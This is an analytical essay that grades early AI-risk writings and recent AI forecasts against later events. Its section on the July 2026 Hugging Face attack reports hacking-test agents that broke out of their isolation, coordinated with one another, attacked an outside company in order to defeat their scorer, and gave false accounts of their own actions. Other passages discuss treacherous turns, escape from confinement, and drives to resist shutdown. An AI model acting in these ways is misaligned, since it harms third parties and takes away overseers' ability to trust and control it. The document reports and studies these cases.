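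A later editor can call a passage a "veiled" warning even where the author did not state one. Of these authors, only Wiener in 1960 and Good in 1970 explained how machines might escape control and also seriously asked readers to do something about it.

| Text | What it claimed | Mechanism given | Date given | Tone | How people use it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Among the Machines*, 1863 | Machines will rule and keep people as well-treated animals | Selection of machines by their users | None ("in the course of ages") | Satirical | As the first warning of AI risk |
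| Eliot, "Shadows of the Coming Race", 1879 | Unconscious machines may crowd out people | Self-repair and reproduction | None | Ironic; the narrator disowns the idea | As an early picture of a world without minds |
| Turing's two talks, 1951 | Machines can think, may overtake people and may take control | Learning, no death, conversation between machines | Within a thousand years, if at all | Serious about thinking, playful about control | As a founder's warning |
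| Wiener, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", 1960 | Fast learning machines may pursue the wrong purpose | A scoring rule that differs from what people want | None | Earnest | As a statement of the problem of giving AI the right goals |
| *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965 | Survival depends on a machine that would set off an intelligence explosion | Machines that design better machines | More likely than not by 2000 (in 1962 he guessed 1978) | Hopeful, with reservations | As a warning, and as the basic argument for an explosion |
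| Minsky's passage, 1966 | Self-improving programs will evolve rapidly and change human life | A program with a model of its own workings | None | Detached | As a "veiled warning" |

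## Writings on AI risk from 1976 to 2016 compared with later events

The essays of the 1950s and 1960s made few claims definite enough to check against what happened. Later writers made more such claims. A few gave dates, and from about 2000 a small group argued in detail about how an advanced AI would behave and why.

### Weizenbaum, Vinge and Joy

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with such programs. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that short contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He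 concluded that people should not give computers work that calls for wisdom, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if computers became able to do it.

Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) makes claims about what people ought to do, which events cannot refute, but it also contains forecasts. Weizenbaum expected people to credit machines with understanding they lacked, and to rely on programs that nobody fully understood. Both forecasts fit the chatbots of the 2020s, although the second concerned large programs that teams of people wrote over many years. He also thought that the problem of understanding language had no general solution. Chatbots now discuss almost any subject in ordinary language, so he was wrong unless "understanding" means something beyond performance. He assumed that only governments and a few very large corporations would be able to afford speech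 recognition, which phones now include at no extra charge. He warned that people would hand decisions to machines, but he did not expect machines to seize control of those decisions.

In the 1993 essay that quotes Good's forecast, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. That model was not superhuman in general, and the human era has not ended. A defender could still argue that the means existed by then, because "means" is vague enough to fit almost any outcome. The date range is easier to check. No superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005, as Vinge expected,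 and the 2030 limit has not yet passed.

Vinge also argued that nobody could keep such a machine confined, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually offer them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He expected competition to defeat any ban, because those who obeyed it would let somebody else build one first.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves, and he wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. He forecast that by 2030 companies would be able to build, in quantity, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. On a rough count, the best AI chips are already near that mark. Joy expected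 the gain to come from molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements and which he thought would become "enormously lucrative" within the decade. It did not, and engineers kept shrinking silicon circuits instead. He also thought that small groups could do great harm with the new technologies without large facilities, but the leading AI systems need enormous data centres, and self-copying nanomachines do not exist.

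### The safety writers, 2000 to 2014

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, aged 20, helped to found an institute intended to bring about superhuman AI. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading source of warnings against building such AI too soon. Yudkowsky had abandoned the view, which he defended on a mailing list in December 1998, that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had replied to him that a system could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. Bostrom later gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the idea that a mind's intelligence and its goals can vary independently.

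Yudkowsky set out his mature view in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a book chapter he drafted in 2006. He claimed that an AI might pass very quickly from below human ability to far above it, and that it could destroy people out of indifference. He also thought neural networks were a poor foundation for AI because nobody could see how they reached their decisions.

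Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself, gather resources, improve itself and keep its goal unchanged, even if its designer builds in no hostility. He wrote that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and would "try to break into other machines and make copies of itself".

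Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed these arguments at book length. He thought that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably not take decades and might take only days. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour serves its plans, and strikes once it is strong enough to win.

These writings have a mixed record so far. Neural networks are opaque, as Yudkowsky said, but engineers built AI from them. Models have spent years crossing the range of human ability, and they are still above it in some tasks and below it in others. Nobody can yet judge whether the prediction of a treacherous turn was right, because good behaviour cannot refute it. An AI that was biding its time would behave like a harmless one.

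The general ideas were older than these writers. Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines built to serve people and guard them from harm end up interfering with every part of life and lobotomising those who resist. Muehlhauser classifies this as "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for achieving a goal in a way that the people who set it never wanted. The term is newer than the story but fits it. If fiction had already described the problem, the safety writers deserve credit mainly for the argument. They also read and corrected one another, so a correct prediction shared by all three is closer to one success than to three.

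### An AI model marks the old texts

In August 2026 a participant in the early debates asked how prescient the AI-safety writers had been. He chose Yudkowsky's chapter, Omohundro's paper, Bostrom's book and a 2013 conversation he had taken part in with Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. He gave these documents to recent Claude models from Anthropic and asked roughly how accurate or prescient each one seemed and which of its claims were most clearly false or badly calibrated. He then had the models look for faults in their findings and correct them, but he did not check the assessments.

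The models rated both the chapter and the book as mostly right about the kind of problem AI would pose but mostly wrong about the kind of technology it would be. In their assessments, some of the drives Omohundro described had appeared, although AI systems were unlike what he had expected. They rated Yudkowsky as both the most wrong and the most prescient participant in the 2013 conversation.

Joy was wrong about the technology, and this undermines his forecast because his reasons depended on it. Omohundro and Bostrom meant their arguments to hold for any sufficiently capable system that pursues goals, so a different design weakens them less. The same generality makes their arguments hard to refute, because they would fit whichever design arrived.

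The choice of texts is a larger problem. The reviewer picked famous documents from his own circle just after a spectacular event that seemed to prove the circle right. He included no text by an outside critic and didn't say how many texts he could have chosen from. The closest to an opponent was Karnofsky, who had publicly played down the risk before he changed his mind. Amodei now heads the company whose models did the marking. The verdicts may still be right, but each of these choices could have biased them in the same direction.

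The models' training data also covered the outcome and, worse, years of debate about these texts, so when a model finds that Bostrom was right about the problem, it may be repeating his readers' judgment. Asking it to criticise its own findings helps little, because hindsight shapes the criticism too. In a fairer test, someone unfamiliar with the debate, or a model whose training data stopped before 2015, would first list the claims and define what counts as a hit. A second grader would then mark them, together with claims made by sceptics in the same years.

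### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack in July 2026 prompted the review. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, investigated what the agents had done and why. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had got very wrong when the investigation began in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

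She had expected a few agents that escaped separately, or a group that came from a single agent. She had assumed that the notes agents reportedly left for one another were incidental, but found over 70,000 messages and files from less than a week. She had also thought the agents' motive was to steal the answers to their test, but they had already found a general way to cheat. They believed that an automatic scorer would check whether they had reached the answers in the intended way, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the scorer and how to defeat it.

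She was also surprised by how the agents treated one another and their records. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and agents pressed one another to make such sacrifices. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained false accounts of what an agent had done. These looked like small trials. The investigators saw no agent succeed in altering a record afterwards, but they could not rule out that it happened later.

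Of the early writers, Omohundro made the most accurate prediction. He said in 2008 that a system with a harmless-sounding goal would try to break into other machines, because breaking in is useful for many goals. The agents broke into a company to get a good score. Vinge had said that confinement would fail, and Bostrom had listed hacking among the six abilities that would let an AI gain power. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) comes closest on the number of agents. It proposes thinking of the AI in a server farm as "villages of Einsteins all working together" and sharing what they learned.

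The earlier writings match the details of these events less well. Vinge and Bostrom expected confinement to fail against a mind far beyond ours, which these agents did not have. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky ran experiments in which he played an AI and tried to talk a human guard into letting him out, whereas the agents in July talked only to each other. Bostrom imagined that stupid systems would cause the early accidents, leading the public to conclude that cleverer AI was safer, while a dangerous AI would keep quiet until it could win. The OpenAI agents did harm because they were capable, and they left tens of thousands of messages about it.

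Omohundro also argued that a rational system would have a drive to guard against "counterfeit utility", meaning anything that made its goal look fulfilled when it was not. The agents instead spent much of their effort producing counterfeits. A defender of the theory can answer that an agent that wants only the score still gets what it wants when it cheats, and that may well be correct. But then the theory fits both behaviours until someone establishes what the agent wants, which nobody had done in advance. I also know of no early text that describes agents giving up their own success for their peers.

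A sceptic could also object that Omohundro's robot was built for chess, whereas OpenAI had set its agents to hack, so their breaking into software is weaker evidence for his argument than a chess program doing the same would be. The incident still supports him because the agents went far outside their task to a company that had no part in it. Cotra judges the incident far more severe than any earlier one on public record. Compared with the cheating known six months before, she writes, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover by AI. That is an impression, which cannot be checked against any scale. Her list of surprises is firmer evidence, because she is a specialist in AI risk who knew the old arguments and still could not work out from them what had happened, even after the first reports were out.

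### Cegłowski's talk, claim by claim

Texts that dismissed the warnings should also be judged against later events. On 29 October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski told a conference in Zagreb that superintelligence was an idea that "eats smart people". He published the text on his blog, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). Boing Boing's *AI Alarmism* (2016) recommended the talk and called the fear of superintelligence "fundamentally evidence-free". MIRI published a point-by-point reply to Cegłowski in January 2017.

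Cegłowski first gave eleven arguments against the idea itself. The marks in the table are open to dispute, and the Claude models that gave them knew the outcome, as would anyone giving them now.

| Cegłowski's claim in 2016 | MIRI's reply in 2017 | Evidence by late 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "General intelligence" is too vague, and may not be a quantity that anyone can maximise | The argument survives without the term | People still dispute whether AI has it, but models keep improving at many tasks at once | Half right |
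| An AI on a server has no agency and must talk people into things (Stephen Hawking cannot talk his cat into a carrier) | An internet connection is enough | Agents attacked a company without persuading anyone | Wrong |
| Even an AI with a body might fail to make people obey (nor could Einstein easily force his cat) | People are easier to persuade than cats | No AI far above human ability exists to test this | Open |
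| Less intelligent creatures can win, as emus did against Australian soldiers | Repeated contests favour the cleverer side | The same | Open |
| People cannot even build a secure webcam, so they will not build a safe superintelligence | True, so give AI limited tasks | Agents got around the isolation meant for them | Right |
| Complex minds have complex motives, not one simple goal | A complex system can serve a simple goal | Agents helped their peers at their own cost, but in the service of cheating | Half right |
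| Progress comes from pouring data into simple, opaque networks, which leave nothing to improve recursively | Perhaps, but the work should start anyway | Data and opacity: yes. But AI now helps to build its successors | Half right |
| A brilliant AI might do nothing much, like a brilliant but idle roommate | Companies profit from AI that does more | Hundreds of agents joined ambitious projects that nobody had set them | Wrong |
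| As in a brain, there may be no single part to keep improving | Software can patch or copy itself | AI speeds up AI research, but people still direct it | Open |
| An AI would need a long childhood at human speed, perhaps decades | Machines can pool experience in parallel | Companies train models in months | Wrong |
| Intelligence belongs to civilisations more than to single minds | Machines can join forces faster than people | About 1,200 agents did more together than alone | Half right |

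On this marking, one of Cegłowski's claims is right, four are half right, three are wrong and three remain open. The right one, that people cannot build anything securely, hardly helps his case, because it is a reason to worry about powerful AI. MIRI accepted it as a reason not to attempt a design that has to be perfect. In the half-right rows, Cegłowski often described the technology better than the people he was mocking, but then drew a reassuring conclusion that did not follow. He saw in 2016 that progress came from data and large networks, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom had not made central. He was also right that groups matter more than lone geniuses, but he did not consider that the machines might form a group.

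Cegłowski's other arguments are that belief in AI risk makes people grandiose, resembles a religion and attracts would-be heroes. These can all be true of a correct belief, so later events cannot test them. Two others are easier to check. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because no experiment could test it with the technology of the day. MIRI's author agreed that this was a huge problem. The criticism was true then but is much less so now that investigators can read the transcripts of agents that misbehaved. Cegłowski also warned that the data-driven route to AI would reward companies for collecting as much data as possible. MIRI's author dismissed this as unrelated to the subject, but developers later trained their models on as much text as they could find.

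Cegłowski ended by comparing the alarmists to atomic scientists so absorbed by the chance of igniting the atmosphere that they forgot they were making bombs. He said the pressing dangers were surveillance, careless automation and people using AI to exploit other people. He gave no dates or quantities, so this is a warning rather than a forecast. It does not rule out the danger the alarmists feared, since both can be real.

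MIRI's side also made mistakes. To show that an AI could learn quickly, the author guessed that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had played about as many training games as Lee had, but it had played millions. The reply also lists beliefs that the author's position depended on. One was that companies would have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents, which they have since built. Another was that self-improvement could produce a feedback loop with doubling times closer to weeks than to years, but no loop that fast has appeared. A third was that a general problem-solver would be simpler to build without empathy than with it. That now looks doubtful, at least for outward behaviour, because models that learn from human writing pick up human manners whether or not anyone intends it. Cotra, for example, describes the agents pressing one another into sacrifices "in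 a very human way".

To counter bad ideas about AI, Cegłowski recommended better science fiction, above all by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. MIRI's author answered with a passage from Lem's novel *The Investigation* (1959), in which a character foresees two rival military computers growing until humans have less control over their decisions. He added that this did not prove Lem would have taken his side.

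### Who gets the credit, and who forgets the misses

Some critics have since changed their minds. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that he was dismayed to hear more about AI than about the world's poor at a conference of effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he writes that he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI could prove hugely important. He had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be responding to it. He has concluded that such institutions are worse at prediction than he thought, and that he should trust the people who worried early "much, much more". He discloses that he now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long paid for work on AI safety.

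His change of mind carries some weight because it required an embarrassing admission. But he credits these people with being open to a possibility, not with predicting a date or a mechanism, and he notes that they disagreed with one another then and still do. His sample is also shaped by later events. He recalls meeting Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who shaped the character of its models, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. He says he does not remember everyone he met, and any estimate of how often such people were right should also count those he has forgotten.

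Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long before, and doubted that the safety movement had changed the course of AI for the better. But this reader granted that the movement had been right about how fast AI would progress, and called that "a huge update". Another suggested that the early warnings might have started the race to build AI sooner. Neither point shows that the forecasts were wrong, because people can predict an event correctly and still fail to prevent it, or even help cause it.

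Whether someone warned early is a separate question from how far to trust them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects Yudkowsky's dramatic mistakes, such as his belief in his late teens and early twenties that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. The critic takes such cases as evidence of a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and notes that overconfidence is one way to be early. A commenter replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people with clean records never made a large claim. These positions are compatible, since Yudkowsky may be good at identifying which dangers deserve study but poor at estimating how probable they are.

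The critic later conceded that the examples were the first that came to mind and that the post should have said so. Supporters choose their examples just as freely. In the forum thread *What predictions from theoretical AI Safety research have been confirmed* (freedomandutility, 2024), a member asked which predictions had come true, and others answered that people would let AI "out of the box", that intelligent systems would not automatically be moral, and that AI minds would be strange. The member did not ask which predictions had failed. Most of the listed items have no date or measure, and one contributor introduced his own as "not predictions as such".

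The people who warned about AI risk also don't form a single group whose record anyone could count. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to this view than expected. Because members of "the AI-safety community" disagree, people who say the community was right can usually find a member whose view supports the claim.

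Some insiders complain that the same looseness hides failed predictions. One of them, who had joined the debates in 2019, looked back after GPT-4 came out. In 2019 the researchers Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had written about a household robot that breaks things while cleaning because nobody remembered to tell it not to. Yudkowsky had described a grimmer case, in which a machine gets someone's mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up. GPT-4 rarely made such mistakes, because it usually understood what people meant. The insider expected many colleagues to respond that this understanding had never been the hard part, but could find almost nobody who had said so at the time.

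Several researchers answered the complaint in different ways. One had written since 2014 that AI would learn to predict human approval long before it became dangerous, and that his real fear was deception by systems too clever to check. Another admitted having thought of the task as writing down a goal for the machine to maximise, a view the researcher called "clearly wrong", and having doubted that ordinary deep learning could lead to general intelligence. Someone also pointed to a warning in a comment from the period that methods for stopping a robot from breaking vases might fail for a superintelligence. So the complaint is fair for part of the field, and the people it fits least had already put their views in writing.

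A similar dispute arose in the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective on research into giving AI the right goals. Wei Dai, a longtime participant, objected that it left out MIRI's old plan to have its own small team build a self-improving "Friendly AI". Others asked for proof that MIRI still intended this in 2016. Dai cited the plan as it stood around 2013, his failure to find a clear retraction, and what a former employee had told him. This is decent evidence that MIRI had the plan in 2013, but weak evidence that it still did in 2016. Even people who were there could not settle what their best-known institute had been planning ten years earlier.

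The Hugging Face attack also bears on the older dispute over whether the hard part would be getting a machine to understand what people want. The agents tried to fool the scorer, which suggests they knew there was an intended way to solve their tasks and knew they were not following it. This counts against the writers who expected understanding to be the hard part, and supports those who had said that a machine could understand perfectly well and still do something else.

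## Recent AI forecasts graded against what happened

Since 2020 several writers have forecast AI's development, often year by year, with many more dates and numbers than Good, Vinge or Bostrom gave. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021 and led a second one, "AI 2027", in 2025. Between the two, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". Readers can now check many of the claims. The two later texts became famous before anyone knew how they would turn out, so their fame can't be the result of later readers picking forecasts that happened to match events.

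### How to grade a story

A narrative forecast describes the future as a story. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he writes his best guess about the next year, then continues from there to the year after. A long story of this kind is almost certain to get something wrong. If it makes 35 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is 0.9^35, or about 2.5%. Graders therefore mark the claims one by one.

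The grader first splits the text into claims and decides what would have to happen for each to count as correct, ideally before checking what did happen. After marking the claims, the grader asks how many of the correct ones an informed person would have expected anyway, since it takes no foresight to predict that a growing industry will still be growing next year.

A reader who graded "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2025 followed most of this procedure. For example, the grader rewrote Kokotajlo's remark that the hype was building as the claim "In 2022, the hype is building". Each claim scored 0 if it was wrong, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if right. The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to go on, and multiplied the two numbers to get a score for "smartness". The scheme came from an earlier study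 of twentieth-century futurists.

This multiplication favours bold authors. Someone who repeats what experts already agree on (difficulty 2) and is always right scores 4 per claim. Someone who makes only the wildest claims (difficulty 5) and is right half the time scores 5 on average, because wrong claims lose no points. Probabilities would help, because a grader could check whether about 70% of the claims an author marked as 70% likely came true, but Kokotajlo's story gives none.

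The marks also depend on who gives them. The grader spent roughly an hour marking, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. A language model that the grader had mark the claims for the first two years differed from the grader's marks by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model could not search the web, which explains some of the gap. It also marked a prediction about 2030 as if that year had already happened.

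### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The grader found 35 claims about the years 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The bottom row sums the yearly rows. The grader's published totals of 19, 8 and 6 add up to only 33. A commenter noticed the error but proposed a total of 37, which is also wrong. The published average mark of 1.43 out of 2 is slightly higher than the 1.34 calculated from the rows. The errors are small, and by any of these figures Kokotajlo got slightly more than half of his claims fully right.

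His accuracy fell from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third. With so few claims, this could be chance. If he had been as likely to be right about the third year as the first, a drop at least this large would occur about one time in nine. But one would expect accuracy to fall in a story where each year builds on guesses about the year before.

*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on that scenario, suggests that a reader who missed the date could take his 2021 post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Only 54% of the 2021 post's claims were fully right, so as a history it would be very garbled. The praise makes more sense as a judgement of the overall story, which was more accurate than many of its details.

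In 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo expected companies to turn programs that predict text into chatbots, then have the chatbots write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and finally combine several of them into "bureaucracies" that check one another's work. Companies did roughly this, and they now call the last two steps chain of thought and agent frameworks. He told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be with the technology he already had. This looks like foresight about the order of events on the definition used for the older texts, since he had reasons and they held up. He said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

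He also reviewed the predictions he got wrong. He had expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 and had overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He thought agents would come from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but companies instead trained them on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, but had not worked out how much it would cost to process the images. He was too cautious about chatbot use, predicting that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. By his account, the number is already in the billions.

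Kokotajlo's largest miss concerned politics. In his story, a flood of AI propaganda and censorship drives liberals and conservatives onto separate internets, with another for a coalition led by Mormons. He concedes that he was probably wrong. But only the platforms and the people who run the bots have the data, so he thinks the propaganda could be as effective as he feared without anyone noticing, or could have almost no effect. The forecast of separate internets can be graded as wrong, but the more important claim, about how much AI shapes opinion, may never be graded reliably.

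The 2025 grader also had the impression that the technical claims did better than the social ones. This is a reason to be cautious about using the 2021 essay as evidence that "AI 2027" is reliable, because the most alarming chapters of "AI 2027" depend on how governments and companies behave. When Collier asked how much more she should trust him after his success, Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He said that "AI 2027" covers fewer years than the earlier scenario but more changes in technology.

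### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's essay appeared in June 2024 and runs to 165 pages. Two people published scorecards for it in 2026, one in March and the other at about its second anniversary. The later scorecard gave these marks:

| Prediction | Mark in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Effective computing power (hardware and better algorithms together) grows about tenfold a year | On track |
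| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of his figures |
| Open-source AI fades, which gives the United States a lasting advantage | Wrong |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion happens between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives somebody a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

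All three successful forecasts concern inputs or measured ability. The claims that made the essay famous are in the last four rows, and none of them has a result yet.

The two scorecards differ on Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake. In the March scorecard, it was revenue. He had predicted that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best available figure was $60 billion. A reader objected that an error of less than a factor of two, with months still to go, was not so bad, and the author softened the wording. The later scorecard notes that revenue was behind but does not grade it. Its clearest mistake is open-source AI, because free Chinese models were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones.

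Even that verdict depends on how one reads the claim. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the best models would remain proprietary, he was right. The grader preferred the broader reading because the essay's advice depends on it. Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories to guard their secrets so that the United States would keep its lead, and secrecy achieves much less if anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later. The grader also said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the question.

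It is harder to choose fairly which claims to grade. Readers of the March scorecard complained that it gave too little attention to the race between the United States and China, which is central to the essay, and its author added a section on it. The later scorecard acknowledges that concrete predictions are easiest to grade, so any scorecard tends to favour numerical claims over strategic ones that may matter more.

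AI did much of the work on both scorecards. For the March scorecard, Anthropic's model Claude wrote the substantive analysis, Google's Gemini criticized it in two rounds, and the human author supplied the prompts and framing. The later scorecard discloses that Claude helped substantially with research and drafting, but says that a human reviewed the sources and takes responsibility for the grades. Its author also knew the March scorecard and used its revenue figure. The two scorecards therefore do not count as independent opinions where they agree.

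### "AI 2027", graded by its authors

"AI 2027" follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the first clumsy AI agents of 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. The authors deliberately filled it with predictions that could fail. In February 2026 they graded those for 2025 themselves, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). (Kokotajlo founded the project to write the scenario.)

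The review scored progress by its pace relative to the scenario, so 1 means reality moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs faults in real software, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation passed $500 billion four months late. The review's overall estimate was about 65% of the predicted pace.

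The grade depended on how they combined the measures. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. They averaged by category instead because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which would otherwise have dominated. The choice was sensible and does not seem self-serving, since it lowered their grade.

The result on another of their measures depends heavily on which forecast curve is used. METR estimates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Progress was at 66% of the pace of the curve published with the scenario, but they had drawn that curve wrongly. Against a central curve from the model behind the scenario, progress was at 104%. A critic could reasonably hold them to the published curve, but the corrected one is the better test of whether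 their reasoning worked.

AI 2027's authors judged most of the scenario's descriptions accurate too. Companies did advertise agents as personal assistants, and few people used them. But they concede that some descriptions were easy to get right. For example, their account of how companies train models to follow a written list of principles was already true when they published it. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas they put the real lead of the top American company at two months at most.

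Second Thoughts (2026), a newsletter on AI, objected that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as test scores and data centres. The most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, and the authors had given themselves only 17% on that. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the low mark came mostly from misjudging the situation at the time they wrote the scenario.

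Invented numbers can illustrate their answer. Suppose they believed in early 2025 that AI made research 1.3 times as fast, and expected 1.6 times a year later. Suppose the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35. The speed-up then grew by 0.25, close to the expected 0.3. But measured from the mistaken start of 1.3, it grew by only 0.05, or 17% of the expected amount. The answer is fair about the trend, which they may have predicted correctly. But it also means they misjudged the starting value of the measure that matters most to their forecast, and nobody can observe that measure directly.

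### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The forecasters use their grades to revise their forecasts. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, they reasoned, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or somewhat later if investment slowed. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported in April 2026 that they had moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, but by then they were already shifting back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

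In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead regraded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as predicted, and used 75% for their projections. Some of the rise from the earlier 65% may be due to changes in what they counted. They dropped the test-score predictions for mid-2025, which had included the poor result on SWE-bench, and some predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace.

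The scenario's biggest error was its prediction that AI would rise among the public's concerns. The survey chosen to measure this showed no rise. The authors wondered whether it was the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader replied that he trusted the survey more than their impression, because people who follow AI closely mostly hear from others who react to it. A reply from the authors' side agreed that people with no other information should trust the survey too, but suggested that the category might not belong in the grade, since public attention does not make AI develop faster. That is true, but the authors raised the point only after the prediction had failed, and dropping the category would have improved their score.

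A chapter set in mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", also did badly. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. The authors thought they would have heard if this had happened. Their forecast about the technology did better. They had put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and one index of AI ability showed a gap of about four months.

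On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that events were ahead of the scenario in one respect. From METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. In August they had thought that events were moving more slowly than in the scenario.

The August grade combines many measures, while the November result covers only AI's contribution to AI research, where the forecasters had earlier given themselves their worst marks. Such a large reversal is a reason to doubt that anyone can yet grade this measure well. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic's complaint that METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

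People close to the subject had expected a smaller speed-up. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement Kokotajlo partly relies on, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But Zvi also worries about overreaction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the authors do, and asks whether people should let a few points on a graph move their forecasts so far.

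Naam reaches the opposite conclusion from records of real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than in "AI 2027", so the gap was widening. He argues that tests favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark the answers, whereas real work is messier. But he has little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable records, and METR's estimate is about Anthropic alone. The two assessments therefore cover different companies and different kinds of task, and both may be right about their own data. A fair test would need records of real work from Anthropic.

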